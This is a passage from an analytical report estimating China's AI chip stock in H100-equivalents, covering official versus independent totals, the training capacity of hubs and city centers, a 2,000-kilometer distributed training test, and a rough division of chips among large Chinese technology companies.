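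If the independent estimates are roughly right, the official total for June 2025 was clearly too low. Chinese customers had by then bought nearly all of the 460,000 H100e of legal imports. Zakaria's estimates of smuggled chips add 140,000 for 2024 and about 155,000 more if half of the 2025 deliveries came before July. Together these make about 755,000 H100e, which leaves only about 45,000 H100e of the official total for Chinese chips, even though Huawei had been producing Ascends in quantity for more than a year. By the end of 2025 the official total had nearly caught up with the independent one, and it has probably passed the independent total since, so the two were close at that point partly by coincidence of timing.

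A foreign government would have trouble using either number to check the other. The range for chips inside the country is 1.1 to 3 million H100e, so if China declared 1.6 million for the end of 2025, the undeclared remainder could be anywhere from zero to 1.4 million.

### How officials compile the total, and why it doubled

Neither agency seems to have published its method. Xinhua's account of the National Data Administration's report gives the total, the precision and the number of server racks in use, but does not explain who counted the chips or how. Older and local documents contain hints. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* calculated an earlier national total. It based its figure for general-purpose computing on servers alone and left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Provincial officials appear to work from lists of facilities. For example, the Jiangsu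 provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the province had 284 data centers operating at the end of 2025, with 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing.

If the national total is a sum of such reports, it can rise because owners install new chips or because officials count existing chips for the first time. Both probably contributed to the doubling in 2025.

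The total doubled in the six months after the end of June 2025, when MIIT put it at 788,000 PFLOPS. The doubling is sometimes dated from 28 August, which would make it four months. On that day Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, gave a total of 780,000 PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), but his figure was probably about two months old. Gu Yekai reported in February 2025 that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected 1,037 EFLOPS (1,037,000 PFLOPS) by the end of the year. The official total was about 50% higher.

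Some of the growth was real. According to China Daily (2026), Guizhou, a hub province, nearly tripled its computing power in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90 percent of it intelligent computing. That is an increase of about 100 EFLOPS. There was also enough space for the new AI chips. The number of standard racks in use rose 27 percent, from 10.85 million in June to 13.73 million in December. Chinese statistics define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the increase represents about 7 gigawatts. The new chips would have needed only about 1.7 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's data center in Horinger, where 170 megawatts power the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

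It is harder to see where the chips came from. The official total grew by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, when Nvidia was selling almost nothing legally in China. Even if owners switched on half of all the Chinese chips in Zakaria's count (about 450,000 H100e) during those six months, and half of the year's smuggled chips arrived then too, about 200,000 H100e would remain unexplained. Better reporting is the most natural explanation, though the independent counts may be too low.

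A change in numerical precision probably isn't the reason, because Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the June 2025 figure as FP16, the same precision as the later figures. This isn't quite certain, since Tao writes for a consultancy and Huanqiu's report of the ministry's speech doesn't state the precision.

### What China acquired in 2026

In one forecast, Chinese buyers would acquire compute equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, so this is roughly 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. About 60 percent would be legally imported H200s and 25 percent Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascend chips made abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. The forecast did not include rented chips.

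Legal imports have fallen far short of the forecast, which implies about 480,000 H200s, since an H200 counts as one H100e. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October would amount to 80,000 to 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each. Unless Nvidia resumes shipments before the end of the year, China will have received about a fifth or less of the H200s in the forecast.

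Huawei cannot easily make up the difference, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in September Epoch expected Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million H200s would have given China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

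If the rest of the forecast was right, China will acquire only about 400,000 H100e in 2026, near the bottom of the range. But the official total grew by a million H100e in the first nine months. Some of that growth must come from chips that owners had bought in 2025 and were still installing, and some probably comes from better reporting again. Smugglers or Chinese chipmakers may also have delivered much more than expected. A researcher could test this by checking whether official growth slows once the backlog is gone, though it had not slowed by September.

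The independent estimates are still fairly close to the official total. Adding nine months of the reduced forecast to the independent estimates for the end of 2025 gives about 2.1 to 2.4 million H100e inside China in September 2026, compared with 2.6 million in the official total.

### Origin, owner and place

AI chips can be classified by origin (legally imported, smuggled or Chinese-made), owner, location, and whether their data center is connected to the national network. Groups can be added together only if they are all defined by the same attribute. Legally imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips together make up the stock inside China. That stock already includes the chips in the hubs and in clusters that belong to technology companies, the military or state research institutes, so adding them to it would count them twice.

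The Huawei data center in Horinger belongs to several of these groups. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it is in the Inner Mongolia hub and contains Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Huawei owns. Its 81,000 H100e are therefore 9 percent of the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count, and also part of the totals for China's technology companies and for the hubs. Adding those three totals together would count every chip there three times. News reports can encourage this sort of mistake. Huanqiu, for instance, gave the national total of 1.88 million PFLOPS as the size of the computing network.

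Chips outside the mainland can be added to the domestic stock only if both totals count chips by location. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's. Zakaria's remote pool is defined by use and includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad. If Tencent buys H200s and keeps them in another country, they could be counted twice, as Chinese chips in an ownership total and again in the remote pool. Smuggling can also cause double counting, because a server that a company installs in Malaysia and later sends to China could be in both the remote and smuggled pools unless someone removes it from the remote pool.

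## What the hubs and local computing centers can run

Few of the data centers that Chinese cities and telecom operators have built could train a model near the state of the art. The biggest telecom cluster with a published capacity would need more than a year for a training run that a frontier developer would want to finish in about three months, and a typical city center would need decades. Most of these centers can still run finished models or adapt them to a customer's needs. The hubs also contain much larger private clusters.

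### The size of a frontier training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in 100 days using 10^26 arithmetic operations, a modest target for 2026. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations by this rule. The target is less than three times that.

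A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second (the H100 at FP16), the developer needs

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.40 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 H100s

or about 28,900 PFLOPS of peak speed. The number of chips rises in proportion to the size of the run. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a rated speed of about 0.8 PFLOPS at FP16, so the same job takes more of them, and more again if Huawei's software makes poorer use of the hardware.

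| Training run | H100s at 40% utilization | 910Cs at 40% | 910Cs at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 36,000 | 48,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 146,000 | 181,000 | 241,000 |

The 40 percent figure is generous for most Chinese centers. In its November 2025 study, CAICT considered 40 to 50 percent good and found that clusters generally did worse. Training at FP8, however, would cut the number of H100s needed by up to half.

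A center that fails this test may still be able to train a good model. The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would occupy only about 1,160 chips for 100 days, though experiments require chips too. To match the largest American training runs, a company would need a cluster that passes the test, probably by a wide margin.

### City centers and the 42 large clusters

CAICT has a lower standard. For pretraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, it considers a cluster of 10,000 high-end accelerators, with at least 1 EFLOPS, necessary. For inference, or for training and adapting models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, it considers a center of about 100 PFLOPS sufficient. That is equivalent to only about 100 H100s, and many local centers are not much bigger.

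The table shows how long several centers would take to complete the 10^26 run at FP16 speeds and 40 percent utilization. It assumes, generously, that all the chips in each center can work on one job.

| Center | PFLOPS | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Average data center in Jiangsu | 230 | 34 years |
| Wuhan's AI computing center | 400 | 20 years |
| Average operating center in Strider and SCSP's data | 3,700 | 2.1 years |
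| China Mobile, Harbin | 6,930 | 14 months |
| Huawei, Horinger | 80,000 | 5 weeks |

The Jiangsu average is the provincial government's total for intelligent computing divided by 284 data centers. Some of those centers probably have no accelerators, which would make the average for the rest higher. However, the average is similar for a platform in the city of Wuxi, which according to CAICT combines 20 centers with a total of 3,555 PFLOPS, or 178 each.

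*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence firm Strider and the policy organization SCSP, gives a much higher average of about 3,700 PFLOPS per center. It lists capacities for 94 operating centers, which add up to more than 350,000 PFLOPS. The report covers specialized AI centers and supercomputing centers, so it presumably misses many small server rooms. It also uses the maximum planned capacity for centers being built in phases, and the numerical precision behind its figures could not always be established. The true average for working chips is therefore probably lower.

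The best evidence for larger clusters is an official count, which found 42 clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators in China at the end of 2025. The count appears in GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), a summary of the annual Digital China report. The summary does not name the owners or the chips, and a cluster's compute depends heavily on its chips. Ten thousand H20s have 1,480 PFLOPS, ten thousand 910Cs about 8,000 and ten thousand H100s 9,890. None of these would complete the example run in less than 290 days, so a cluster's inclusion in the count does not show that it can train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

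If the 42 clusters were on average as fast as China Mobile's cluster in Harbin, together they would have 291,000 PFLOPS, or 18 percent of the national total at that date. The true share could easily be half or twice that. Private companies own some of the 42, since CAICT mentions clusters of this size at Alibaba and Baidu, so the state-owned share is smaller.

China is now building larger clusters. In July 2026 Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the country's first domestically produced cluster of that size. HK01 has reported that it is in use. Each chip would need only 0.29 PFLOPS for the cluster to pass the test, less than a third of an H100's performance. The 2026 government work report also proposed very large AI clusters as national infrastructure, according to *国外超大规模智算集群体系结构发展的10个趋势*,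 a paper on foreign cluster design.

### Chips and connections

Many local centers have an awkward mixture of chips. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes China's high-end AI compute as "few, mixed, scattered". Nvidia chips are scarce, and many resellers and operators have divided up the supply. Chinese chipmakers use different designs that need different software. Local governments also treated AI centers as public works, so each city got some chips, but few got enough for a large cluster.

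A China Mobile pool in Shandong, one of CAICT's examples, has 1,024 accelerators from a single Chinese maker, 304 of one model and 720 of its predecessor. That mix is relatively easy to manage by local standards. When a training job runs on unequal chips, engineers must give the slower ones less work, or the faster ones will sit idle. Five months later, in its April 2026 report on AI computing services, CAICT still listed mixed hardware in different regions, network bottlenecks and the mismatch between supply and demand as constraints.

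State-funded centers are also moving to Chinese chips. Tao wrote in November 2025 that new guidelines required any data center with government support to use Chinese chips, and that owners of unfinished projects had to replace foreign ones. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to large facilities that used Chinese chips. The shift probably makes the chips in state centers easier to trace to a manufacturer, but harder to use for a frontier training run while Huawei's software lags behind Nvidia's.

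Well-engineered clusters of Chinese chips can train large models. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* describes a system of 18,432 Chinese accelerators on an Ethernet network that lets chips read each other's memory directly. Its engineers halved the time a model takes to resume after a failure. They concluded that the cluster could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters and might "in future" support trillions. The system may be the one in Harbin, since Harbin's 6,930 PFLOPS divided by 18,432 chips gives 0.38 PFLOPS each, about right for an Ascend 910B.

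China's telecom operators have trained models on such clusters. According to CAICT, China Mobile trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a cluster of at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips. By the rule of thumb above, that took at most 1.8 × 10^25 operations, about half as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It took fewer if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A cluster of Harbin's size could perform that many operations in 75 days at 40 percent utilization, so the best operator clusters can do serious pretraining.

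Newer hardware reduces the networking problem by joining more chips into a "supernode", a group with links so fast that software can treat it almost as one computer. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) describes Huawei's newest supernode, shown at a Shanghai exhibition in July, which contains 1,024 Ascend 950 chips and provides 1 EFLOPS at FP8. This equals about 500 H100s. A developer using FP8 at 40 percent utilization would need 29 of these supernodes for the example run and would still have to connect them.

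### Who owns the compute in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou

Inner Mongolia had 297,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing in May 2026, about a seventh of the national total, according to Global Times. That capacity is ten times what the example run needs. Electricity for data centers there costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, which makes the region attractive for long training runs.

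Huawei, a private company, has a data center in Horinger with about 81,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, or 80,000 PFLOPS at FP16. That would be 27 percent of Inner Mongolia's intelligent computing and two thirds of the AI compute in Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger. Hohhot had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of compute, 96 percent of it intelligent, according to 廉 (2026). These shares are approximate because the estimates have different dates and officials may not have counted all of Huawei's chips.

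The telecom operators' share is probably smaller. China Mobile runs a cluster of more than 10,000 accelerators in Hohhot, and if it is the same size as the one in Harbin, it accounts for about 2 percent of the region's total. China Telecom also has a public AI center in Inner Mongolia, but CAICT does not state its capacity. That leaves well over half of the region's compute without an identified owner. ByteDance's cloud company is among the private firms that have built there.

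Guizhou's capacity is harder to divide among its data centers. The province had 150 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including at least 135,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing. China Daily reports that the province had 50 data centers built or under construction. If all 50 were complete, the average would be 2,700 PFLOPS, less than a tenth of what the test requires.

A Guizhou center that appears to belong to China Telecom has grown from 2 PFLOPS to more than 10,000, according to an engineer's account in Huanqiu. That would be roughly 7 percent of the province's intelligent computing. A public center at the hub's main site had 116 PFLOPS, less than 0.1 percent of the provincial total, according to CAICT's 2025 study. Private tenants such as Tencent may own most of the rest, but other state-owned companies could own much of it, and the provincial figures don't separate private from state-owned capacity.

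National surveys don't settle the question either. Strider and SCSP identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers of Chinese AI centers: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. They counted organizations rather than shares of compute, and many of the companies are state-owned. For example, the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center is a venture between Huawei and two state-owned firms. A declaration would have to list such a center as Huawei's, the city's or both.

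### Training across 2,000 kilometers

Small centers would matter much more if engineers could connect them. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, argues that better networks can partly make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. In an October 2026 article that Ginger River Review translated, he writes that training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart has reached 98 percent of single-site efficiency. He wants to join the country's centers into "one immense supercomputer".

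The claim probably comes from a test that 周 and colleagues describe in their white paper, because the laboratory, distance and result all match. They used 24 H20 chips in two data centers, labeled Qingyang and Hangzhou, connected by 2,000 kilometers of fiber. The model had 101 billion parameters and was an enlarged version of Mixtral, an open French model.

The engineers divided the model's layers into six stages and placed some at each site. The chips at one site processed a small part of the data and sent their results to the other site, which ran the next layers. The first site then started on the next part of the data, so both could work at once. This "pipeline" sends much less data over the long link than other ways of splitting a model, but it leaves some chips idle at the start and end of each training step, when the pipeline is partly empty.

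| Change to the setup | Seconds per step, one site | Seconds per step, two sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Chips compute while data travels | 60.7 | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| Larger batch of data per step | 210.4 | 214.8 | 97.95% |

The middle result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the engineers compared a two-site run that used the improvement with a single-site run that did not. The last result is a fairer comparison. The pipeline was partly empty for a smaller share of the time when each step had 128 sequences of text instead of 30.

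The long link also needed protection from other traffic. When the engineers added competing data, the time per step rose from 68.4 to 171.1 seconds. With a control system that guarantees timely delivery, it was 70.2 seconds. According to Liu's article, transmission efficiency on ordinary networks halves when more than 0.5 percent of data packets are lost, and falls almost to zero above 1 percent.

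The experiment shows that distance alone need not slow training much, but it does not show that China could train a frontier model this way. Its 24 H20s have about 3.6 PFLOPS, one eight-thousandth of what the example run requires, and the engineers measured training speed without training a model to completion.

Scaling up would be difficult for two reasons. First, a large cluster runs many copies of the pipeline in parallel, and under the white paper's formula, traffic between sites grows with the number of copies. In groups of 24, 29,000 H100s would form about 1,200 pipelines. If each needed 10 gigabits a second, the low end of what the white paper considers necessary, together they would need 12 terabits a second. Second, H100s compute nearly seven times as fast as H20s, leaving less time for data to travel.

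The other difficulty is that the 98 percent efficiency came from using a larger batch. Each step used 2.1 million tokens for a single pipeline, so 1,200 pipelines would process 2.5 billion tokens per step. Meta used at most 16 million for Llama 3.1 405B, because a model learns less from each additional token when a step becomes very large. A bigger model would need more chips per pipeline and therefore fewer pipelines, but even a tenth of 2.5 billion tokens is far too many. With smaller batches, efficiency would drop toward the earlier results.

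No independent group appears to have replicated the 2,000-kilometer result. Liu gave the same 98 percent figure in an article on Huanqiu, but he described steps that took about 16 seconds. That matches none of the timings in the white paper and may come from another run. Public demonstrations of the experimental network behind his work have mostly been data transfers, such as one of 72 terabytes over 1,000 kilometers that Tom's Hardware reported.

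Other Chinese organizations have done related tests. China Telecom trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 1,024 accelerators at more than 95 percent of single-site efficiency, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. It used over 40 times as many chips as Liu's colleagues did, but the fiber was only 120 kilometers long. CAICT reports over 95 percent efficiency in a 300-kilometer test by China Unicom. The white paper also mentions a 1,500-kilometer run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two operators, and criticizes others in the industry for disclosing few details of their experiments.

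周 and colleagues intend their system for ordinary companies that adapt an existing model with a few dozen chips for perhaps three days. A national pool of mixed, scattered hardware could be quite useful to such companies. The researchers do not expect frontier developers to use the system. They write that anyone training a very large general model will want all the chips in one building or, failing that, in two or three centers in the same city.

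### Inference and idle capacity

Small centers are much better suited to inference. The underwater AI center off Hainan, an island province outside the hubs, has 2,000 PFLOPS and can handle about 7,000 conversations a second, according to Strider and SCSP. In the Shaoguan data center cluster, China Telecom's engineers tuned Huawei supernodes to produce 2.5 to 4.3 times as much text per chip when running a full-size DeepSeek model, CAICT reports.

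Inference at the hubs and local centers is likely to grow. Li Wei, a CAICT official, said in September 2025 that centralized training used more than 70 percent of compute, and predicted that distributed inference would eventually use more than 70 percent (杨, *算力需求重心从训练转向推理 全球AI基础设施建设全面加速*, 2025). Corvino's estimate for ChatGPT-style services and other uses suggests that inference already accounts for most compute, so Li's figure for training may be too high. Distant centers could also help train frontier models by generating their attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, though the developer would still need a large central cluster to update the model.

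Whether small centers have room for such work depends on what "idle" means. A rack can be empty, a server can have no customer, or a customer can rent a chip and barely use it. Reports often do not distinguish between these cases.

In 2025 the complaints were mainly about a lack of customers. In another Purple Mountain white paper from August 2025, *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书*, 侯, 张 and colleagues wrote that the state had built a lot of public compute but not fully used it. 周 and colleagues attributed some of the idle capacity to DeepSeek, because many companies stopped training their own models after it released a strong one for free, and no longer needed the clusters they rented. Both papers promote a system for sharing idle chips, but CAICT, which had less to gain, shared the concern about local state-run centers. It gave no national vacancy rate, and its success stories included centers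 in Ningbo and Lichuan that reported more than 80 percent use.

By mid-2026 chips were in short supply. China's AI services were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day by the end of March, more than 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. In July Dong Longfei, an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads, told Yang that demand for compute exceeded supply. Cao Zhiguang of Sugon said that coordination between centers had raised use across the supercomputing network from under 50 percent to full load, according to Xinhua. Both men work for companies that sell hardware, and Cao's claim does not cover the many city centers outside that network.

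The shortage has probably filled the better centers, but it has not used up all the spare capacity. UDN reported in 2026 that only seven provinces had filled more than 75 percent of their data center racks, although that figure includes racks for ordinary servers. Fang Lei's low figure for GPU use in June covers chips that customers already have, and he told China Securities Journal that high-performance compute was scarce at the same time. Despite the shortage, Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion when he visited a computing center region in Inner Mongolia on 16 October.

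No published series compares vacancy in local AI centers before and after the shortage, so it is unclear whether the 2025 complaints still apply in late 2026. The remaining spare chips are probably not the ones frontier developers want. A developer short of H100s gains little from a few hundred older accelerators in a distant city, unless it can use them for inference.

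## Clusters owned by China's large technology companies

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei probably own between 330,000 and 800,000 H100e inside mainland China, which is between a seventh and two fifths of the AI compute there. None of them publishes a count of its chips. The range comes from dividing legal imports among the companies and adding the Chinese-made chips that researchers can trace to them. It excludes compute they own or rent abroad.

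### Spending and sites

Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies and report their capital spending. Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 and Tencent spent 79.2 billion in 2025, according to *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. These figures cover each company's total capital spending, including buildings, ordinary servers and projects abroad.

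ByteDance is privately held, and the estimates of its spending come from unnamed people. Two reports from May 2026 differ by a factor of more than two. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported a budget increase, which The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives as from 160 billion to over 200 billion yuan. Bloomberg's sources spoke of up to $70 billion, or 400 to 500 billion yuan. The reports also disagree about 2025. Bloomberg puts spending that year at about $25 billion, but Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) describes the first budget for 2026, $23 billion, as a significant increase on the year before. The sources were probably referring to different kinds of spending.

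| Company | Capital spending, yuan | Kind of figure | Main mainland sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 170 billion (2025); 200–500 billion planned (2026) | Press, unnamed sources | Ulanqab; Datong (outside the hubs) |
| Alibaba | 126 billion (year to March 2026) | Company | Zhangbei, Ulanqab, Hangzhou, Nantong, Heyuan |
| Tencent | 79.2 billion (2025); 90–100 billion expected (2026) | Company; analysts | Huailai, Gui'an |
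| Baidu | About 40 billion expected (2026) | Analysts | Yangquan (outside the hubs) |
| Huawei | No figure for data centers | – | Horinger |

The analysts' expectations come from 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026), which also reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce for nine cloud companies. Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, isn't one of them, so its data center spending is the hardest to estimate.

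Most of the sites are in hub regions. Zhangbei and Huailai are counties of Zhangjiakou, where Alibaba opened a large facility in 2016, according to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, a vendor's list that deserves less trust, includes Alibaba's sites in Hangzhou, Nantong and Heyuan and ByteDance's in Datong. Datong and Yangquan are in Shanxi, which is outside all eight hubs. The smaller data center clusters in the Yangtze River Delta and Guangdong probably mainly serve companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

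Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers from Beijing, is China's largest base for intelligent computing, ahead of Zhangjiakou, according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba's cloud company arrived in 2020, ran out of capacity there after demand jumped in late 2023, and now operates nearly half of the city's data centers. The main attraction is cheap electricity, which saves a one-gigawatt data center about 5 billion yuan a year.

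The largest site that researchers have tied to one of the five companies is also in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus of the data center operator VNET contains 123,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". That would be about 150,000 chips, with 50 percent more compute than Huawei's own site in Horinger. If all of them could work on one job at 40 percent utilization, they would finish the example run of 10^26 operations in 24 days. VNET has described the campus as meant for large language models and training-related work.

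If ByteDance owns these chips, they account for much of the compute in Inner Mongolia that had no identified owner. Epoch's estimate implies that the campus has about 120,000 PFLOPS, compared with 297,000 for the whole region five months earlier, in May. Epoch based its estimate on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, and assumptions about which chips were available, rather than on a count of chips.

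### Turning a budget into chips

Spending is often the only public clue to a company's chip purchases. The conversion takes three numbers besides the budget:

H100e = budget × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

ByteDance initially budgeted $23 billion for 2026, and Tech Digest reports that about half, $11.8 billion, was for AI processors. How much compute that buys depends on which chips the company chooses.

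| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | H100e for $11.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $27,000 | 1 | 437,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about $28,000 | 0.81 | 345,000 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400 | 0.15 | 155,000 |

The H200 price is the one Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The Huawei price is inferred from Epoch's estimate of the VNET campus's total cost, $8.4 billion or $68,000 per H100e, assuming that half of this pays for chips. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell to China, and its value of 0.15 is based on the assumption that it is about as fast as an H20.

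The result is 155,000 to 437,000 H100e, a nearly threefold range even with the budget held fixed. Using Bloomberg's budget figure of $70 billion and the same share for processors raises the upper end to 1.3 million.

Even the smaller amounts may be too high, because the companies may not find enough chips for sale to use their budgets. Buyers in mainland China will most likely acquire only about 400,000 H100e in total in 2026. ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s by August. It can spend some of its budget abroad, where it has projects in Thailand and Finland, and some on chips that arrive later. Spending is therefore a fair basis for comparing the companies, but it doesn't reliably show how many chips each has installed.

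### Legal Nvidia chips and Beijing's objections

The companies bought most of their Nvidia chips before the summer of 2025. H20s account for about half of these chips' combined speed. The rest comes mostly from A100s, A800s and H800s from before late 2023, which are more useful for training than H20s.

Then the Chinese government began to obstruct the purchases. In August 2025 it told companies to stop buying H20s over security concerns, which left 700,000 promised chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Those chips would have added about 105,000 H100e. A month later the internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.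 When Washington allowed H200 sales to China that December, Chinese officials discussed requiring buyers to take a set ratio of Chinese chips with every purchase (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)).

*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports US licenses for 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, in addition to Tencent's 150,000. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tencent's total was split evenly between H200s and comparable AMD chips, and that ByteDance received permission for about the same combination. The AMD share may partly explain why press reports give lower H200 allowances. The license records, which run to May, list all these orders as "not shipped".

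Far fewer chips have reached the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would amount to at most about 89,000 H200s. The number may be lower because the sales figure includes all licensed Hopper-generation chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The companies could add the new chips to their older Nvidia clusters, but the deliveries so far aren't enough on their own to give any of them a frontier training cluster.

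Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into mainland China. The Chinese authorities had told ByteDance and Tencent to send most of their orders there, though neither company has a data center in the city, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because that many chips would cost about $16 billion. Either most of them still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, or Reuters' two sources overstated the number.

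If the stockpile is real, it would matter a great deal for a declaration, because it equals at least a quarter of the compute on the mainland and could go into service within months of a decision in Beijing. Hong Kong is part of China, but at least one earlier official count of the country's computing power left it out.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said Nvidia expected to supply only 5 to 10 percent of that, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

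### The companies' own chips

Alibaba and Baidu design their own accelerators. By the end of 2025, Alibaba's T-Head had made chips equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. These may not all be in Alibaba's data centers. The Insider reported that a T-Head chip was among nine Chinese types that passed a government security review in May 2026, which opened the way to customers with stricter data protection rules. About 70 percent of Alibaba's chip spending reportedly goes to Chinese suppliers, which would include T-Head.

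Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, is smaller. Cambricon ranked ahead of it with 44,000 H100e by the end of 2025, so Kunlunxin must have made less than that. Baidu said in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips. ByteDance has a chip team of about 1,000 people, whose processor is said to be comparable to the H20 (Ferra.ru's *ByteDance потратит около 14 млрд долларов на ИИ-ускорители Nvidia за год* (2026)). No production figures for it are public.

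Some of these designs depend on foreign factories. Under US rules that took effect in November 2026, foreign manufacturers need a US license to make advanced chips for Chinese companies. Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The article doesn't name the customers, so the effect on Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance is unclear.

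### A rough division by company

Nobody has published a breakdown of the Chinese stock by company. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together and leaves the division for later work. A rough division is possible if we assume, first, that the four internet companies bought between half and all of the 460,000 H100e of legal imports. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* similarly uses Nvidia's revenue in China as a proxy for purchases by the large technology companies. The second assumption is that the four companies bought in proportion to their capital spending in the table above, using 2025 figures for ByteDance and 2026 figures for Baidu.

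| Company | Share of legal imports, H100e | Other chips traced to the company | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 94,000–188,000 | 10,000 H200s; up to 123,000 H100e in Ulanqab | 100,000–320,000 |
| Alibaba | 70,000–140,000 | Up to 70,000 H100e from T-Head | 70,000–210,000 |
| Tencent | 44,000–88,000 | 10,000 H200s | 55,000–100,000 |
| Baidu | 22,000–44,000 | Up to 44,000 H100e from Kunlunxin | 20,000–90,000 |
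| Huawei | – | 81,000 H100e in Horinger | At least 80,000 |

The low totals assume that the companies hold none of the chips marked "up to". The true figures could lie outside these ranges. The table may overstate ByteDance's share of imports, since the company spends some of its money abroad. The other numbers are more likely to be too low, because the table leaves out gray-market chips and most of Huawei's production. Huawei had made about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and the sites in Horinger and Ulanqab account for less than a third of that. The other four companies probably bought some of the rest.

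### Shared infrastructure in Shaoguan and Ulanqab

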